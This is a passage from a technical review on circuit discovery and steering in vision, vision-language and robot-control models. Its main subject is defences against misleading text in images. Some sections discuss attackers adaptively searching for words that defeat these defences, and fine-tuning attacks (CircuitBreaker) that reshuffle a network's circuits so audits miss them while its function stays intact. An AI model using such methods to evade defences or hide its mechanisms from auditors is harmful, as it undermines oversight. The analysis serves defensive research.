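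θ′ = θ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻).

In all 30 combinations of model and type of request, this edit affected harmless requests less than an unrestricted weight edit did. Part of that advantage could come simply from changing fewer weights, so Kasliwal and colleagues also ran the procedure on the same number of the lowest-scoring parts, in two models and for five types of request.

In five of the ten comparisons, training the lowest-scoring components changed the target behaviour more than training the circuit did, and in four of those five it also affected harmless requests much more. In the other five, four of them in Llama 3.2 3B, it changed the target behaviour less. Training can evidently produce a behaviour from components that score low on causal importance, much as ROME can insert a fact in an unexpected layer. In some models, training the circuit changes the target behaviour more selectively. The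 size of this advantage is uncertain because each comparison uses a single training run and doesn't match the edits for strength.

Circuits can also shift during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models of about 7 and 8 billion parameters and traced their circuits at successive steps. The circuits shifted considerably, even for tasks the models already did well, and attention components shifted more than MLP blocks. Freezing everything outside the original circuit could therefore block components that training would otherwise use. Chen, Chen and colleagues suspect that training only the circuit appears to work well partly because researchers have tried it mostly on factual knowledge, which depends more on the stable MLP blocks. The typographic circuits of Hufe and colleagues consist entirely of attention heads, so they may be a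 poor guide to which weights to fine-tune. This problem doesn't affect switching the heads off, because that leaves the weights as they were when the researchers found the circuit.

The results vary by model here too. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning on corrections to an AI agent's mistakes with fine-tuning only the layers identified by causal tests. In Qwen, the restricted method clearly outperformed ordinary fine-tuning with all three random seeds and left general ability unchanged. In Gemma and Nemo the restricted method collapsed, and in OLMo-3 it eroded behaviour that training should have preserved.

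### What directions and circuits share

The studies so far treat a circuit as a place to intervene. Cheng and colleagues instead started with an intervention, a steering vector, and looked for the circuit through which it takes effect. They compared activations in steered and unsteered runs and scored each connection by how much of the change in the answer it carried. The behaviour was again refusal. In three language models, about a tenth of the connections after the steered layer recovered 85% of the steering effect.

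In two of the models, a difference-of-means vector and two trained vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. Yet their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

The 90% figure is the number of shared connections divided by the size of the smaller circuit, which is a generous measure. If two circuits of 900 connections share 810, their overlap is 90% on this measure. Żukowska and colleagues instead divide by the number of connections found in either circuit, which gives 810/990, or 82%. Cheng and colleagues also applied all the vectors at the same layer in each model, so the vectors had the same starting point. Still, it is hard to explain why the circuits are interchangeable unless the vectors set off much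 the same computation.

They also found that steering works mainly through the information that attention heads pass on. Steering lost only about 9% of its effectiveness when they froze the attention weights, which determine where each head attends, but 64% when they froze the information that heads read and pass on. Hufe and colleagues block misleading text by changing where heads attend, so the two kinds of intervention use different parts of a head. Either might work in a vision model, but the result suggests that a direction in the residual stream can change the answer without redirecting attention.

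Cheng and colleagues chose the direction and layer for their steering vector before they mapped the circuit, and the vector already worked without the map. This favours steering without a circuit search to some extent, though the map helps to explain why the vector works.

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, get the circuit and the direction from one calculation. To study how a model chooses between "Paris" and "Rome", they run each word through the model alone and subtract the final activations. The difference is a target direction. They then run two prompts that lead to the different answers and give each component the score

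S(c) = Δo(c) · t(c),

where Δo(c) is the change in the component's output between the prompts and t(c) is the target direction translated into the component's own coordinates. If a head's output changes by (2, 1) and the target is (1, 0), the head scores 2. The scores add up to the whole change along the target.

The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from simple gradient scoring and somewhat less faithful than those from EAP-IG. Because the method scores each component's own output, it could give two redundant paths high scores, whereas a sequential search would drop one. Removing a high-scoring component may therefore have little effect.

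Steering along such directions at 25 attention heads also changed the emotional tone of a small model's writing. A classifier recognised the intended emotion in 69.8% of the texts, compared with 53.1% when the researchers asked for it in the prompt. Results varied widely by emotion, with recognition rising from 49.0% to 87.8% for joy but falling from 55.1% to 24.5% for anger. More importantly, Saurez and colleagues chose the number of heads by performance and did not steer random heads for comparison. Their experiment shows that one analysis can supply both a location and a direction, but not whether the location mattered.

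### Separating the direction from the location

The same uncertainty affects Vi-CD, whose success could be due to the difference-of-means direction it removes, the places that the circuit picks out or the combination. An experiment that crosses several locations with several changes would separate them. None of the studies described so far has run it in full on one vision model:

| Location | Remove the attack direction | Change along a random direction | Set to zero |
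|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | Done by Żukowska and colleagues | Not done | Done for attention heads by Hufe and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues |
| Best single layer | Not done | Not done | Not done |
| All layers | Not done | Not done | Would destroy the model |
| Random places, equal in number to the circuit's | Done by Żukowska and colleagues | Not done | Done for attention heads by Liu and colleagues |

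The zeroing entries only partly fill their cells. They come from different models and from circuits made of heads rather than connections, and they remove or mute only what the heads send to the class token, so you can't combine them with the Vi-CD results to estimate what the direction adds.

In the first column, Vi-CD's random-edge controls show that steering works better at the circuit's connections than at random ones. They don't show why steering random connections also reduced the retrieval of captions about guns. Removing the right direction may help a little even at arbitrary connections, or any disturbance of that size may have the same effect. The second column would distinguish these possibilities.

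Ablating a random direction is too weak a control for ablating the attack direction. In a space of 768 dimensions, only about 3.6% of an activation's length (one divided by the square root of 768) typically lies along a random direction, so ablating it would change almost nothing. A fairer control subtracts a random vector with the same length as the component that the real ablation removes.

Suppose accuracy on attacked images rose by 15 points with the attack direction in the circuit, 5 with the attack direction in random places, 3 with a random direction in the circuit, and 1 with a random direction in random places. Using the attack direction instead of a random one would then add 12 points in the circuit but only 4 in random places. The extra 8 points would come from combining the attack direction with the circuit, so finding the circuit would have been useful. If the gains were instead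 15, 13, 3 and 1, nearly all of the improvement would come from the direction.

These comparisons are fair only if every method loses the same amount of accuracy on clean images, say one point. Researchers should set each method's strength to meet that limit using images kept out of the final test. They should choose the best single layer on separate images too, because picking the best of ViT-B's twelve layers on the test images gives it a small advantage. For the same reason, they should draw the random places several times, as Liu and colleagues did with random heads.

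The most informative missing result is how well the attack direction works at the best single layer, because that is the method someone who had never looked for a circuit would use. Testing it also takes little compute, since 12 layers at 10 strengths require 120 passes over a validation set, while Vi-CD has to patch about 2,200 connections per circuit. If a single layer gave the same protection with the same loss of clean accuracy, there would be little practical reason to search for the circuit. If it did clearly worse, that would be the first direct evidence in a vision model that knowing the connections is more useful than knowing the direction.

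## Whether the control carries over to models that answer questions or move robots

Researchers have tested most defences against misleading text in images on CLIP as a classifier, but image networks now often process images for a larger model. A vision-language model answers questions about a picture, and a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. An intervention that works in a classifier can fail in these models because the larger model may not use the part of the image network that the intervention changes.

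### What the language model reads

In a typical vision-language model, the image network turns the picture into patch tokens, a small connecting network converts them to the language model's width, and the language model reads them together with the question. Many of these models have no class token. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, Gemma 3, which cuts an 896 × 896 pixel image into 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 image tokens for the language model.

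Dyslexify changes only what the selected heads send to the class token, so a language model that reads the patch tokens would receive nearly the same input. The patch tokens could still change slightly because they can attend to the altered class token in later layers. Hufe and colleagues cite attacks on vision-language models as a reason to defend CLIP, but they evaluate their corrected models on classification.

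A vision-language model also lacks the bottleneck that makes blocking a few heads effective in CLIP, because its language model can attend directly to the patches that contain the letters.

### Small gains on attacked questions

Liu and colleagues adapted their head-selection method to seven vision-language models. Because these models have no class token, they scored each head by what it passes to the first image token, in the top left corner. They chose this token because vision transformers are known to reuse uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. They then set the selected heads' outputs to zero for every token, instead of redirecting the class token's attention as they did in CLIP.

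They tested the models on RIO-Bench, using multiple-choice questions that require the model to ignore misleading text in the image. The averages over three levels of difficulty are:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.95% | 63.92% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.11% | 71.69% | 1.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.98% | 66.11% | 1.13 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.24% | 58.47% | 0.23 |
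| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.07% | 53.08% | 0.01 |
| Gemma3-4B | 44.35% | 46.07% | 1.73 |
| Gemma3-12B | 48.24% | 49.78% | 1.53 |

The mean gain is about 1 point, whereas in CLIP the same group's method raised classification accuracy by 7.7 to 36.1 points, depending on the model and test set. The gains in Qwen and Gemma are probably not just noise, because accuracy rose at every level of difficulty in all five models. The intervention had almost no effect on InternVL's accuracy.

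The ablation also changed accuracy on clean images by only −0.3 to +0.6 points, so it seems unlikely that general damage cancelled out the benefits of a strong defence. More likely, the gains are small because the selected heads have little influence on what the language model receives. In CLIP, the method searches only the last fifth of the layers, and by then the patches that show writing may already represent it. The steering experiments by Żukowska and colleagues fit this explanation, since they changed patches as well as the class token and were already effective in early layers.

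Choosing the corner token may also have led the search to the wrong heads. A head that brings information about text to the top left corner doesn't necessarily affect how the other patches represent the text. The November follow-up by Liu and colleagues doesn't resolve this, because its intervention again works through the class token.

A third possibility is that the language model already ignores much of the text. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) found that LLaVA, an earlier vision-language model, could suppress misleading text, and attended to it less, when prompts contained more information. If a question about an object has a similar effect, many of the remaining errors may have nothing to do with the text. A gain of one point could then be a large share of what a defence can achieve. Testing this would require comparing the gain with how much accuracy each model loses because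 of the text, which the main results don't show.

Liu and colleagues compare their intervention only with the unmodified models. Prompting the model to ignore writing would be an obvious baseline and takes almost no effort. Blurring the text would be another, and it should carry over more easily than a circuit because it changes the picture before any model processes it.

### Tracing circuits inside the language model

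If the language model does part of the reading, a circuit for the answer has to include it. Yang and colleagues traced such circuits in Gemma-3-4B, whose language model has 34 layers. They started by training a transcoder for each MLP block. Unlike the cross-layer transcoder that Chen, Li and Peng used on CLIP, each one predicts only the output of its own block:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), output ≈ W₂z + b₂.

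Each layer has 163,840 features, 64 for each of the model's 2,560 dimensions, and only the 48 largest entries of z stay active. The researchers then replace the MLP blocks with the transcoders so that they can follow the computation from feature to feature.

For a given picture and prompt, they hold the attention patterns and the other nonlinear parts fixed at their current values. This makes the model linear around that input, and the influence of feature s on feature t becomes

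A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of all the paths between the two features. If a "planet" feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a "Mars" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to that feature. The contributions add up exactly, but only for this one input.

The resulting graph can contain more than a thousand features, so people have to simplify it. For each feature, they look at the images and texts that activate it most, along with maps of where the image network attends. They group features that seem to have the same function into one node and add up the connections between groups. Adding 30 more pictures of sea otters made the features for one sea otter picture much easier to interpret.

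All this takes a lot of computing time. Training the transcoders took about 60 hours on eight H100 graphics cards. Building a graph for a simple question takes 20 minutes on one card, and collecting examples for about 1,000 features takes another 20 card-hours, not including the labelling.

Yang and colleagues tested the circuits by changing feature activations. In their main example, the model completes "This is the planet" for a picture of Mars. They suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on Earth features they had found in a separate circuit. The later features and the final answer then changed to ones related to Earth.

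This shows that the features affect the answer, but it is weak evidence of control. Yang and colleagues inspected the outputs by eye and give no success rate for patching or steering. They acknowledge that the human effort involved makes quantitative evaluation difficult. They also ran the experiments on the version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP blocks, so the original model might respond differently. Switching on features for "Earth" also supplies the new answer directly. Like Chen, Li and Peng in their work on Waterbirds circuits, they do not compare their features with ones picked by a simple difference of means.

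The circuits may be more useful for diagnosis. When shown a hand with six fingers, Gemma answered "five". The traced circuit led from visual features for a hand to features for the number five, and Yang and colleagues found no feature for six in the graph. The model scored "6" no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. This suggests that suppressing the features for five wouldn't produce the right answer, because the model seems to have no competing evidence for six. They suspect that the image network fails to pass on information about the extra finger, but their graph starts at that network's output, so it can't show why that happens.

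### Steering a robot arm

A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model trained further on recorded robot movements to output action tokens, which software converts into motion. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues steered two such models through selected MLP neurons, without tracing a circuit.

Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Häon and colleagues compared these vectors with the model's vocabulary to see which words each neuron promotes. They grouped neurons that promote words such as "fast", "slow" or "up", either by hand or with an automatic similarity search. They then set all the activations in a group to one fixed value while the robot worked. The method needs no extra training data, which is scarce in robotics.

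The first test used OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on ten long tasks in the LIBERO simulator. Activating "fast" neurons moved the robot's hand 27.7% further on average than activating "slow" neurons. The effect was inconsistent, with reported effect sizes from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one comparison the "slow" neurons apparently produced slightly more movement. Activating "up" neurons in early layers produced an average vertical displacement of 0.007, compared with 0.086 for late layers and 0.098 for all layers. Knowing roughly which layers to intervene in was therefore useful, even without a map of the connections.

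The researchers then used a 3-billion-parameter model, π₀-FAST, on a real UR5 robot arm. They fine-tuned it on 75 recordings of the arm lifting a toy penguin to different heights and 120 of it moving a toy seal at different speeds, without labelling the height or speed. They ran each condition ten times. Activating "low" neurons gave the lowest paths and activating "slow" neurons gave the slowest movements, while activating "high" and "fast" neurons changed little. Adding the words to the prompt had a weaker effect than activating the neurons, and activating random neurons had hardly any effect.

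In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unsteered model's actions. Häon and colleagues recorded how far each steered version would have moved at every step, so the test doesn't show what happens when a slowed-down model has to respond to the results of its own movements. Their main results measure height and displacement, not how often the robot completed the task. They warn that a group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and only success rates would distinguish the two.

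### Adjusting the strength from feedback

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, did measure success. They chose ten neurons in OpenVLA that promote words for directions of movement, again without tracing a circuit. Instead of fixing the strength α, they let a controller adjust it at every step. If e(t) is the difference between the target and the current height or speed, their first controller uses

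α(t) = 4e(t) + 0.5·(sum of the errors so far) + [e(t) − e(t−1)],

limited to between 0 and 20. This is a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering. Suppose the target height is 2 m and the hand rises from 1 m to 1.1 m. The errors are 1 and 0.9, so α = 3.6 + 0.95 − 0.1 = 4.45. The second controller is a small network that reinforcement learning trains separately for each task. Its reward combines the height or speed with completing the task, and it can set a different strength for each neuron.

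The published results cover four groups of LIBERO tasks, and their averages are:

| Method | Success, height test | Mean height | Success, speed test | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.4% | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed strength 5 | 70.8% | 0.79 m | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Fixed strength 10 | 71.3% | 0.79 m | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Fixed strength 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 m | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
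| PID controller | 71.0% | 0.79 m | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 0.79 m | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

Steering at a fixed strength of 20 ruins the tasks. Häon and colleagues also used strengths up to 20, so measuring displacement alone could miss this kind of damage. The controllers avoid the damage but hardly steer the robot. Mean height and speed stay where they were without steering, and the speed is far below the target of 30 cm/s.

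Babu and colleagues point out that the mean is a poor measure of height, because the hand has to go down to grasp things. They prefer the area between the hand's path and a threshold height, added up over the whole run. The controllers barely change that measure either. Averaged over the four groups, it is 96.2 without steering, 97.7 with PID and 96.1 with the learned controller. The area may also be larger when the robot fails, since a run that never finishes has more time to add to the total. In a second model, X-VLA, steering at a fixed strength of 20 raised the area from 162 to 627, while the mean height fell and success dropped from 59% to 25%.

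The choice of neurons could explain the weak effect on height. The search was for neurons related to either "up" or "down", and the PID controller applies the same strength to all ten. If the ten include both kinds, their effects would partly cancel.

The results were better on simulated pick-and-place tasks from another collection, BridgeData V2. The learned controller raised mean speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success from 40% to 48.9%. A fixed strength of 20 raised speed further, to 25.2 cm/s, but success fell to 14.9%. This is the best evidence so far that feedback can change a robot's movements without making it fail more often.

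Steering doesn't explain the learned controller's higher success rates, though. Its training rewards finishing the task, so it may have learned small corrections that help it finish. When Babu and colleagues trained it from scratch instead of starting from the PID controller's values, success fell from 75% to 65%. Their main comparisons don't include a learned controller for ten random neurons, which would show whether the selected neurons matter.

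### A lower threshold for danger

Changing a model's judgements can make more of its answers right without making it better at telling cases apart. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) studied this in a system based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that inspects photographs of buildings after earthquakes. The model first writes a structured description of the damage. It then reads that description together with similar cases and safety rules, and labels the building green, yellow or red, where red means unsafe. Of the 65 test buildings, 37 were unsafe. The model labelled only 10 of those red, and none of the other 28.

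Zhou tried to make the model more cautious by adding a direction for fear. The direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on frightening and neutral photographs in three late layers. Zhou first removed pictures of disasters and damaged buildings so that the direction wouldn't just represent rubble. Adding half of this difference raised the number of unsafe buildings labelled red from 10 to 28, and subtracting it removed every red label.

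Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for such a change. Imagine that the model sums up its evidence of danger in one number per building and answers "red" above some cutoff. Unsafe buildings tend to have higher numbers, but the two groups overlap. The model can improve by separating the groups further, or it can just lower the cutoff, which catches more unsafe buildings and raises more false alarms. If H is the share of unsafe buildings labelled red and F the share of other buildings labelled red, then

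d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. The separation is d′, and c is the position of the cutoff, with zero halfway between the groups. Since z is infinite for a share of zero, Zhou adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. For the unsteered model this gives H = 10.5/38 = 0.276 and F = 0.5/29 = 0.017, so d′ = −0.59 + 2.11 = 1.52 and c = 1.35.

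The table compares this with steering and two alternatives. Some of the counts follow from the published rates:

| Method | Unsafe buildings labelled red (of 37) | Others labelled red (of 28) | Correct on red or not red | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 58% | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear direction | 28 | 10 | 71% | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Random direction of equal length | 12 | 2 | 58% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
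| Lower cutoff on the model's own probabilities | 25 | 13 | 62% | 0.53 | −0.18 |

Steering raised accuracy from 58% to 71%, although d′ did not improve. The gain depends on the test set, where more than half of the buildings are unsafe, so a model that answers "red" more often will usually be right. If only 10% were unsafe and the rates stayed the same, steering would lower accuracy from about 93% to 65%. Whether the new cutoff is better depends on how common unsafe buildings are and on how much worse it is to miss one than to close a safe building.

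The fall in d′ is less certain than the shift in the cutoff. If the unsteered model had given just one false alarm, its d′ would have been about 1.03, the same as with steering. Steering's advantage over lowering the cutoff directly is also small in absolute terms, at three more unsafe buildings caught and three fewer false alarms. An inspector who wants more warnings could start by lowering the cutoff, which is simpler, though these few cases slightly favour steering.

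A lower cutoff describes the pattern of answers but doesn't explain what happened inside the model. Steering only while the model described the photographs produced 94% of the effect, while steering only the final decision produced 6%. Steering also changed the descriptions in ways unrelated to danger. The steered and unsteered descriptions gave the same type of construction for only 27 of the 65 buildings, though only about half of the descriptions followed the required format with or without steering. A user who wanted only a cautious final decision would also get different descriptions.

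Zhou also looked for individual neurons behind the effect. Removing 256 neurons made the model 12.9 percentage points worse at recognising frightening photographs, the task on which Zhou had found them, with almost no effect on its recognition of other emotions. But the neurons' effect, unlike the direction's, did not carry over to the buildings. Doubling or removing the neurons changed the number of unsafe buildings labelled red by only one.

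## How reliable the control is, and how to test it

The neurons that Zhou found in the earthquake system affected one task but barely affected another. A circuit can also fail when the task stays the same. The search might find different components with another sample of images, further training might move the mechanism, or an attacker might use a word that nobody tested. Researchers have measured some of these risks in vision models, but they have mostly checked whether the circuit stays the same rather than whether the control still works.

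### Repeating the search

Żukowska and colleagues ran their circuit search 20 times for each class, each time with a different sample of 128 photographs. They compared the resulting circuits by Jaccard similarity, the same overlap measure they used between classes. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 80, they have 120 distinct edges between them, so their similarity is 80/120 ≈ 0.67.

Circuits for the same class scored between 0.6 and 0.8. If the circuits are equally large, they share 75 to 89% of their edges, so the agreement is better than it looks from the scores. Two random circuits, each with 10% of the model's edges, would score only about 0.05.

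Much of the agreement comes from the 34.5% of edges that appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. (This percentage presumably counts only edges that appeared at least once, since a whole circuit can contain less than 10% of the graph.) Edges leaving attention heads varied the most, and the majority appeared in fewer than half of the runs. This is a problem for edge circuits, which are meant to select among a head's connections. Circuits became more consistent as the sample grew from 8 images to 128, so using more than 128 might help further.

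Circuits with different edges may still give similar control. Żukowska and colleagues averaged their steering results for typographic attacks over 20 circuits, each tested on a random batch of 128 images. For the word "church" in large text, the attack success rate after steering was 2.0%, give or take 1.7 points. Drawing 128 images at random would cause a standard deviation of about 1.2 points even if all the circuits worked equally well. Accuracy on clean images varied by about 6 points both with and without steering, and the circuit can't affect the unsteered model's accuracy. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from the images, and the control may be more repeatable than the circuits.

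This evidence is only indirect, because the reported results use the strength at which attack success had fallen by 90%. If the researchers set that strength separately for each circuit, they would have evened out some of the differences between them. They also measured overlap for circuits that recognise a class, not for the attack circuits they steered. Running all 20 attack circuits at one fixed strength on the same images would show directly how much the control varies.

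### A guarantee about membership

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a method for making circuits less dependent on the choice of images. It works with many existing search algorithms. The method randomly deletes images from the search set, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, after allowing for sampling error. The method certifies a component as outside the circuit if the search leaves it out equally often. It leaves the remaining components undecided and excludes them from the final circuit too.

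If p is the probability of deleting each image, the guarantee covers up to

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

edits to the image set, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one image.

The formula comes from bounding how many runs an edit can change. If someone replaces one image, the deletion step removes it in a share p of the runs, so those runs give the same result as before. The component's selection rate can therefore fall by at most 1 − p. With r edits it can fall by at most 1 − pʳ, and the guarantee holds as long as the rate stays above one half.

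For vision models, Anani and colleagues mostly used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6. With these settings, one edit can lower a rate of 0.95 to 0.55 at worst, and two edits could lower it to 0.31, so the guarantee covers only one edit. Raising p to 0.99 extends the guarantee to 59 edits, but each run then uses only about one image in a hundred. In their tests, the higher setting worked well with 1,000 images per class but not with 50.

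The guarantee is also narrower than the paper's claim that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged". Suppose the search always selects a certain component unless one unusual photograph is in the sample. Without that photograph in the dataset, the component enters the certified circuit. If someone adds the photograph, it will be present in 40% of the runs, so the component's selection rate will fall from 100% to 60% and the method will drop it, changing the certified circuit after a single edit. The proof establishes only that the search will still select the component in most runs.

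The circuits were very stable across 40 repetitions, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.973. But the repetitions changed only the random deletions, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.6 to 0.8 for Vi-CD, where the images changed.

Anani and colleagues also report higher accuracy for their certified circuits, which reached 95% on ImageNet in ResNet-101, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. However, they test each circuit only on images of its own class, the same weakness as in the Vi-CD tests. The certified circuits even scored 98% on ImageNet-O, where no available label is right because the objects belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Much of the gain may come from removing the parts of the model that support other answers. In ViT-B/16, the only vision transformer they tested, certification changed the best accuracy by at most about 2 points.

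None of these experiments involved steering, and a guarantee that a component belongs to a circuit is weak evidence that it gives control over the model. A component that appears in every run may still be redundant. A search can also make the same mistake in every run. For example, if every search image has its text along the edge, a head that responds to the edges of the image could easily pass certification.

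Certifying Vi-CD's circuits would take a lot of computation. Anani and colleagues run 1,000 searches in about 2.4 times as long as one search takes, because they compute each image's scores once and reuse them. Vi-CD searches step by step and can't reuse scores this way, so certifying each circuit would take roughly 150 complete searches, even at a threshold of 0.9.

### When the model changes

A company that updates its model needs to know whether an old circuit still works. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, showed that fine-tuning can alter a circuit while leaving its function intact. Their attack, CircuitBreaker, trains a convolutional network to keep its outputs the same while pushing the circuit's most important weights down the importance ranking that the circuit search uses. The correlation between the old and new importance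 scores fell from nearly perfect to about 0.6, while the neuron at the top of the circuit kept its function. In the paper's 2024 preprint, AlexNet, an older image classifier, stayed at about its original accuracy of 56.5%.

Fine-tuning may have moved the computation to other weights, or the network may have had several sufficient circuits all along and fine-tuning changed only which one ranks highest. Switching off the original circuit in the fine-tuned network could distinguish these explanations. If the neuron stops working, it still depends on that circuit and only the ranking has changed, so a defence built on the circuit would probably still work. The preprint reports no such test, though it would give a user better evidence about control than the correlation does.

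CircuitBreaker is a deliberate attack, and it became less effective when Nanfack and colleagues targeted several circuits at once without losing accuracy. An ordinary update might do less damage. But Chen, Chen and colleagues found in experiments on language models that circuits also shift during normal fine-tuning, so reusing a circuit without retesting it would be risky.

Another of their attacks, ProxPulse, changes which images most strongly activate a neuron, while lowering accuracy by less than 1%. It had much less effect on circuits. In one AlexNet circuit, at least half of the main channels in each earlier layer remained. This counts in favour of circuits over methods that rely on example images to decide what a neuron or feature represents. Someone who uses such images to pick features to suppress could pick the wrong ones if the model has been tampered with.

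Models trained on the same task can also differ. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied 50 models of the fruit fly's visual system. All had the same wiring, taken from maps of the fly's brain, and all learned to estimate motion. Dhawan searched each model for a small set of cell types that preserved its tuning to the direction of motion, and the search succeeded in only 25. Silencing the output of the main motion-detecting cells left 40 models passing at most two of eight test clips, but two models still passed at least six. Part of the damage may be direct, since the silenced cells also supply some of the inputs to the models' final readout. A circuit found in one model may therefore be a poor guide to another, even if the architecture and the task are identical.

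Reversing the fly models' answers took about twice as much image distortion as reversing those of a convolutional network with the same number of parameters, but most of that advantage disappeared when the comparison was with larger convolutional networks.

Dhawan also compared estimates of each connection's importance with the measured effect of intervening on it. Edge attribution patching, the gradient method that Żukowska and colleagues used as a baseline, can estimate the effect of setting a connection to zero or of replacing its signal with an average from other clips. The rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.872 when both used the average, but 0.126 when the estimate assumed zeroing and the test used the average. Both versions still identified the 20 most important connections well, so the mismatch mainly affected the estimated sizes of the effects.

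The same mismatch could affect Vi-CD, which finds edges by swapping in activations from another image but steers by removing a direction. An edge that matters for the swap may matter less for the steering. Dyslexify avoids this because its search switches heads off in the same way as its final defence does.

Replacement signals can also give the model information about the answer. When Dhawan filled the disabled connections with averages from the same clip, the search found very small circuits that seemed to work in 16 of 20 cases. Only three of the 16 contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output, so the other 13 could not have worked by processing the visual input. By design, Vi-CD's replacements come from the same photograph with the object painted out, but it would be worth repeating the search with replacements from unrelated photographs.

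### Steering that works only on average

An intervention can improve a model's average behaviour while making many individual answers worse. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found this in two language models that answered multiple-choice questions about, for example, whether they would accept correction. The researchers added a difference-of-means vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they measured the logit of the answer that showed the target behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They then fitted a line to these differences against strength and called its slope the steerability. For example, if the differences are 1, 2 and 4 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the steerability is 1.5.

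On several of the 40 datasets, steering pushed the model away from the intended answer for nearly half of the questions. Part of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, even though the training examples were balanced. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked when the instructions changed, but less well on average.

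*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) looked for ways to predict these failures. It found that steering was more reliable both when the individual activation differences in the training data pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering direction. Vectors from different kinds of prompts pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

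Researchers could apply both checks to images with almost no effort. For typographic attacks, one would subtract the clean image's activation from the attacked image's for each pair and measure how closely the differences agree. Low agreement would suggest that different words need different directions. Liu and colleagues found that a single average text direction located writing poorly, which suggests that agreement may be low, at least within single attention heads. Nobody appears to have tested whether agreement predicts how well steering works in a vision model.

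The results on typographic attacks are also averages. If accuracy on clean images stays at 80%, the intervention may have changed no answers, or it may have corrected 5% of them and made another 5% wrong. The difference would matter to a user who needs consistent answers. Researchers could report the share of answers corrected and the share made wrong from the runs they already do.

### New words and attackers who adapt

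Hufe and colleagues chose their attention heads using words in Times New Roman, Georgia and Arial, and the defence still worked on new lettering in handwritten notes. Vi-CD still needs an equivalent test with new words. With 13 attack words, one could build a defence from 12, test it on the thirteenth and repeat for each word. The same design would work for layouts. Other scripts, misspellings and symbols would be harder tests, since Goh and colleagues fooled CLIP with a row of dollar signs.

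In these tests, the attacker doesn't know about the defence. Security researchers usually also run adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and tries to get around it. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that this is standard practice but call it infeasible here, arguing that typographic attacks aren't differentiable, so an attacker can't use gradients to optimise one against Dyslexify.

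An attacker can search for an effective word without gradients, even though the choice is discrete. Anyone who can run the defended model can try many variants and keep the one that works best, so a defence with a low average attack success rate can still be vulnerable. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%. Real attempts on the same image aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the average success rate over a fixed set of words could still greatly understate the risk.

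Some attacks would probably get through, because Dyslexify leaves the larger models with much of their reading ability. An adaptive test would measure how easily an attacker can exploit what remains. The attacker should get the same number of attempts against every defence, and an image should count as defended only if all of them fail. Blurring needs the same test, because an attacker could look for writing that the text detector misses.

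### What the language-model benchmarks measure

Research on language models already has shared benchmarks for some of these questions. *AxBench* (2025) compares ways of making a model's answer express a given concept while still following the user's instruction. Another language model rates each answer on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Prompting steered best, followed by fine-tuning. Difference of means did well at detecting concepts in activations, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were not competitive at either steering or detection.

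The result for SAEs is now in dispute. In May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* reported that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It used the same ratings, with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and data from Stack Exchange forums.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) tests explanations instead of steering. One part scores how faithfully circuits of different sizes reproduce a language model's behaviour. Methods that estimate the importance of components or connections, or learn which ones to keep, did best. The other part tests whether a method can find where a model represents an intermediate quantity in its computation. A supervised method did best there, and SAE features were no better than neurons.

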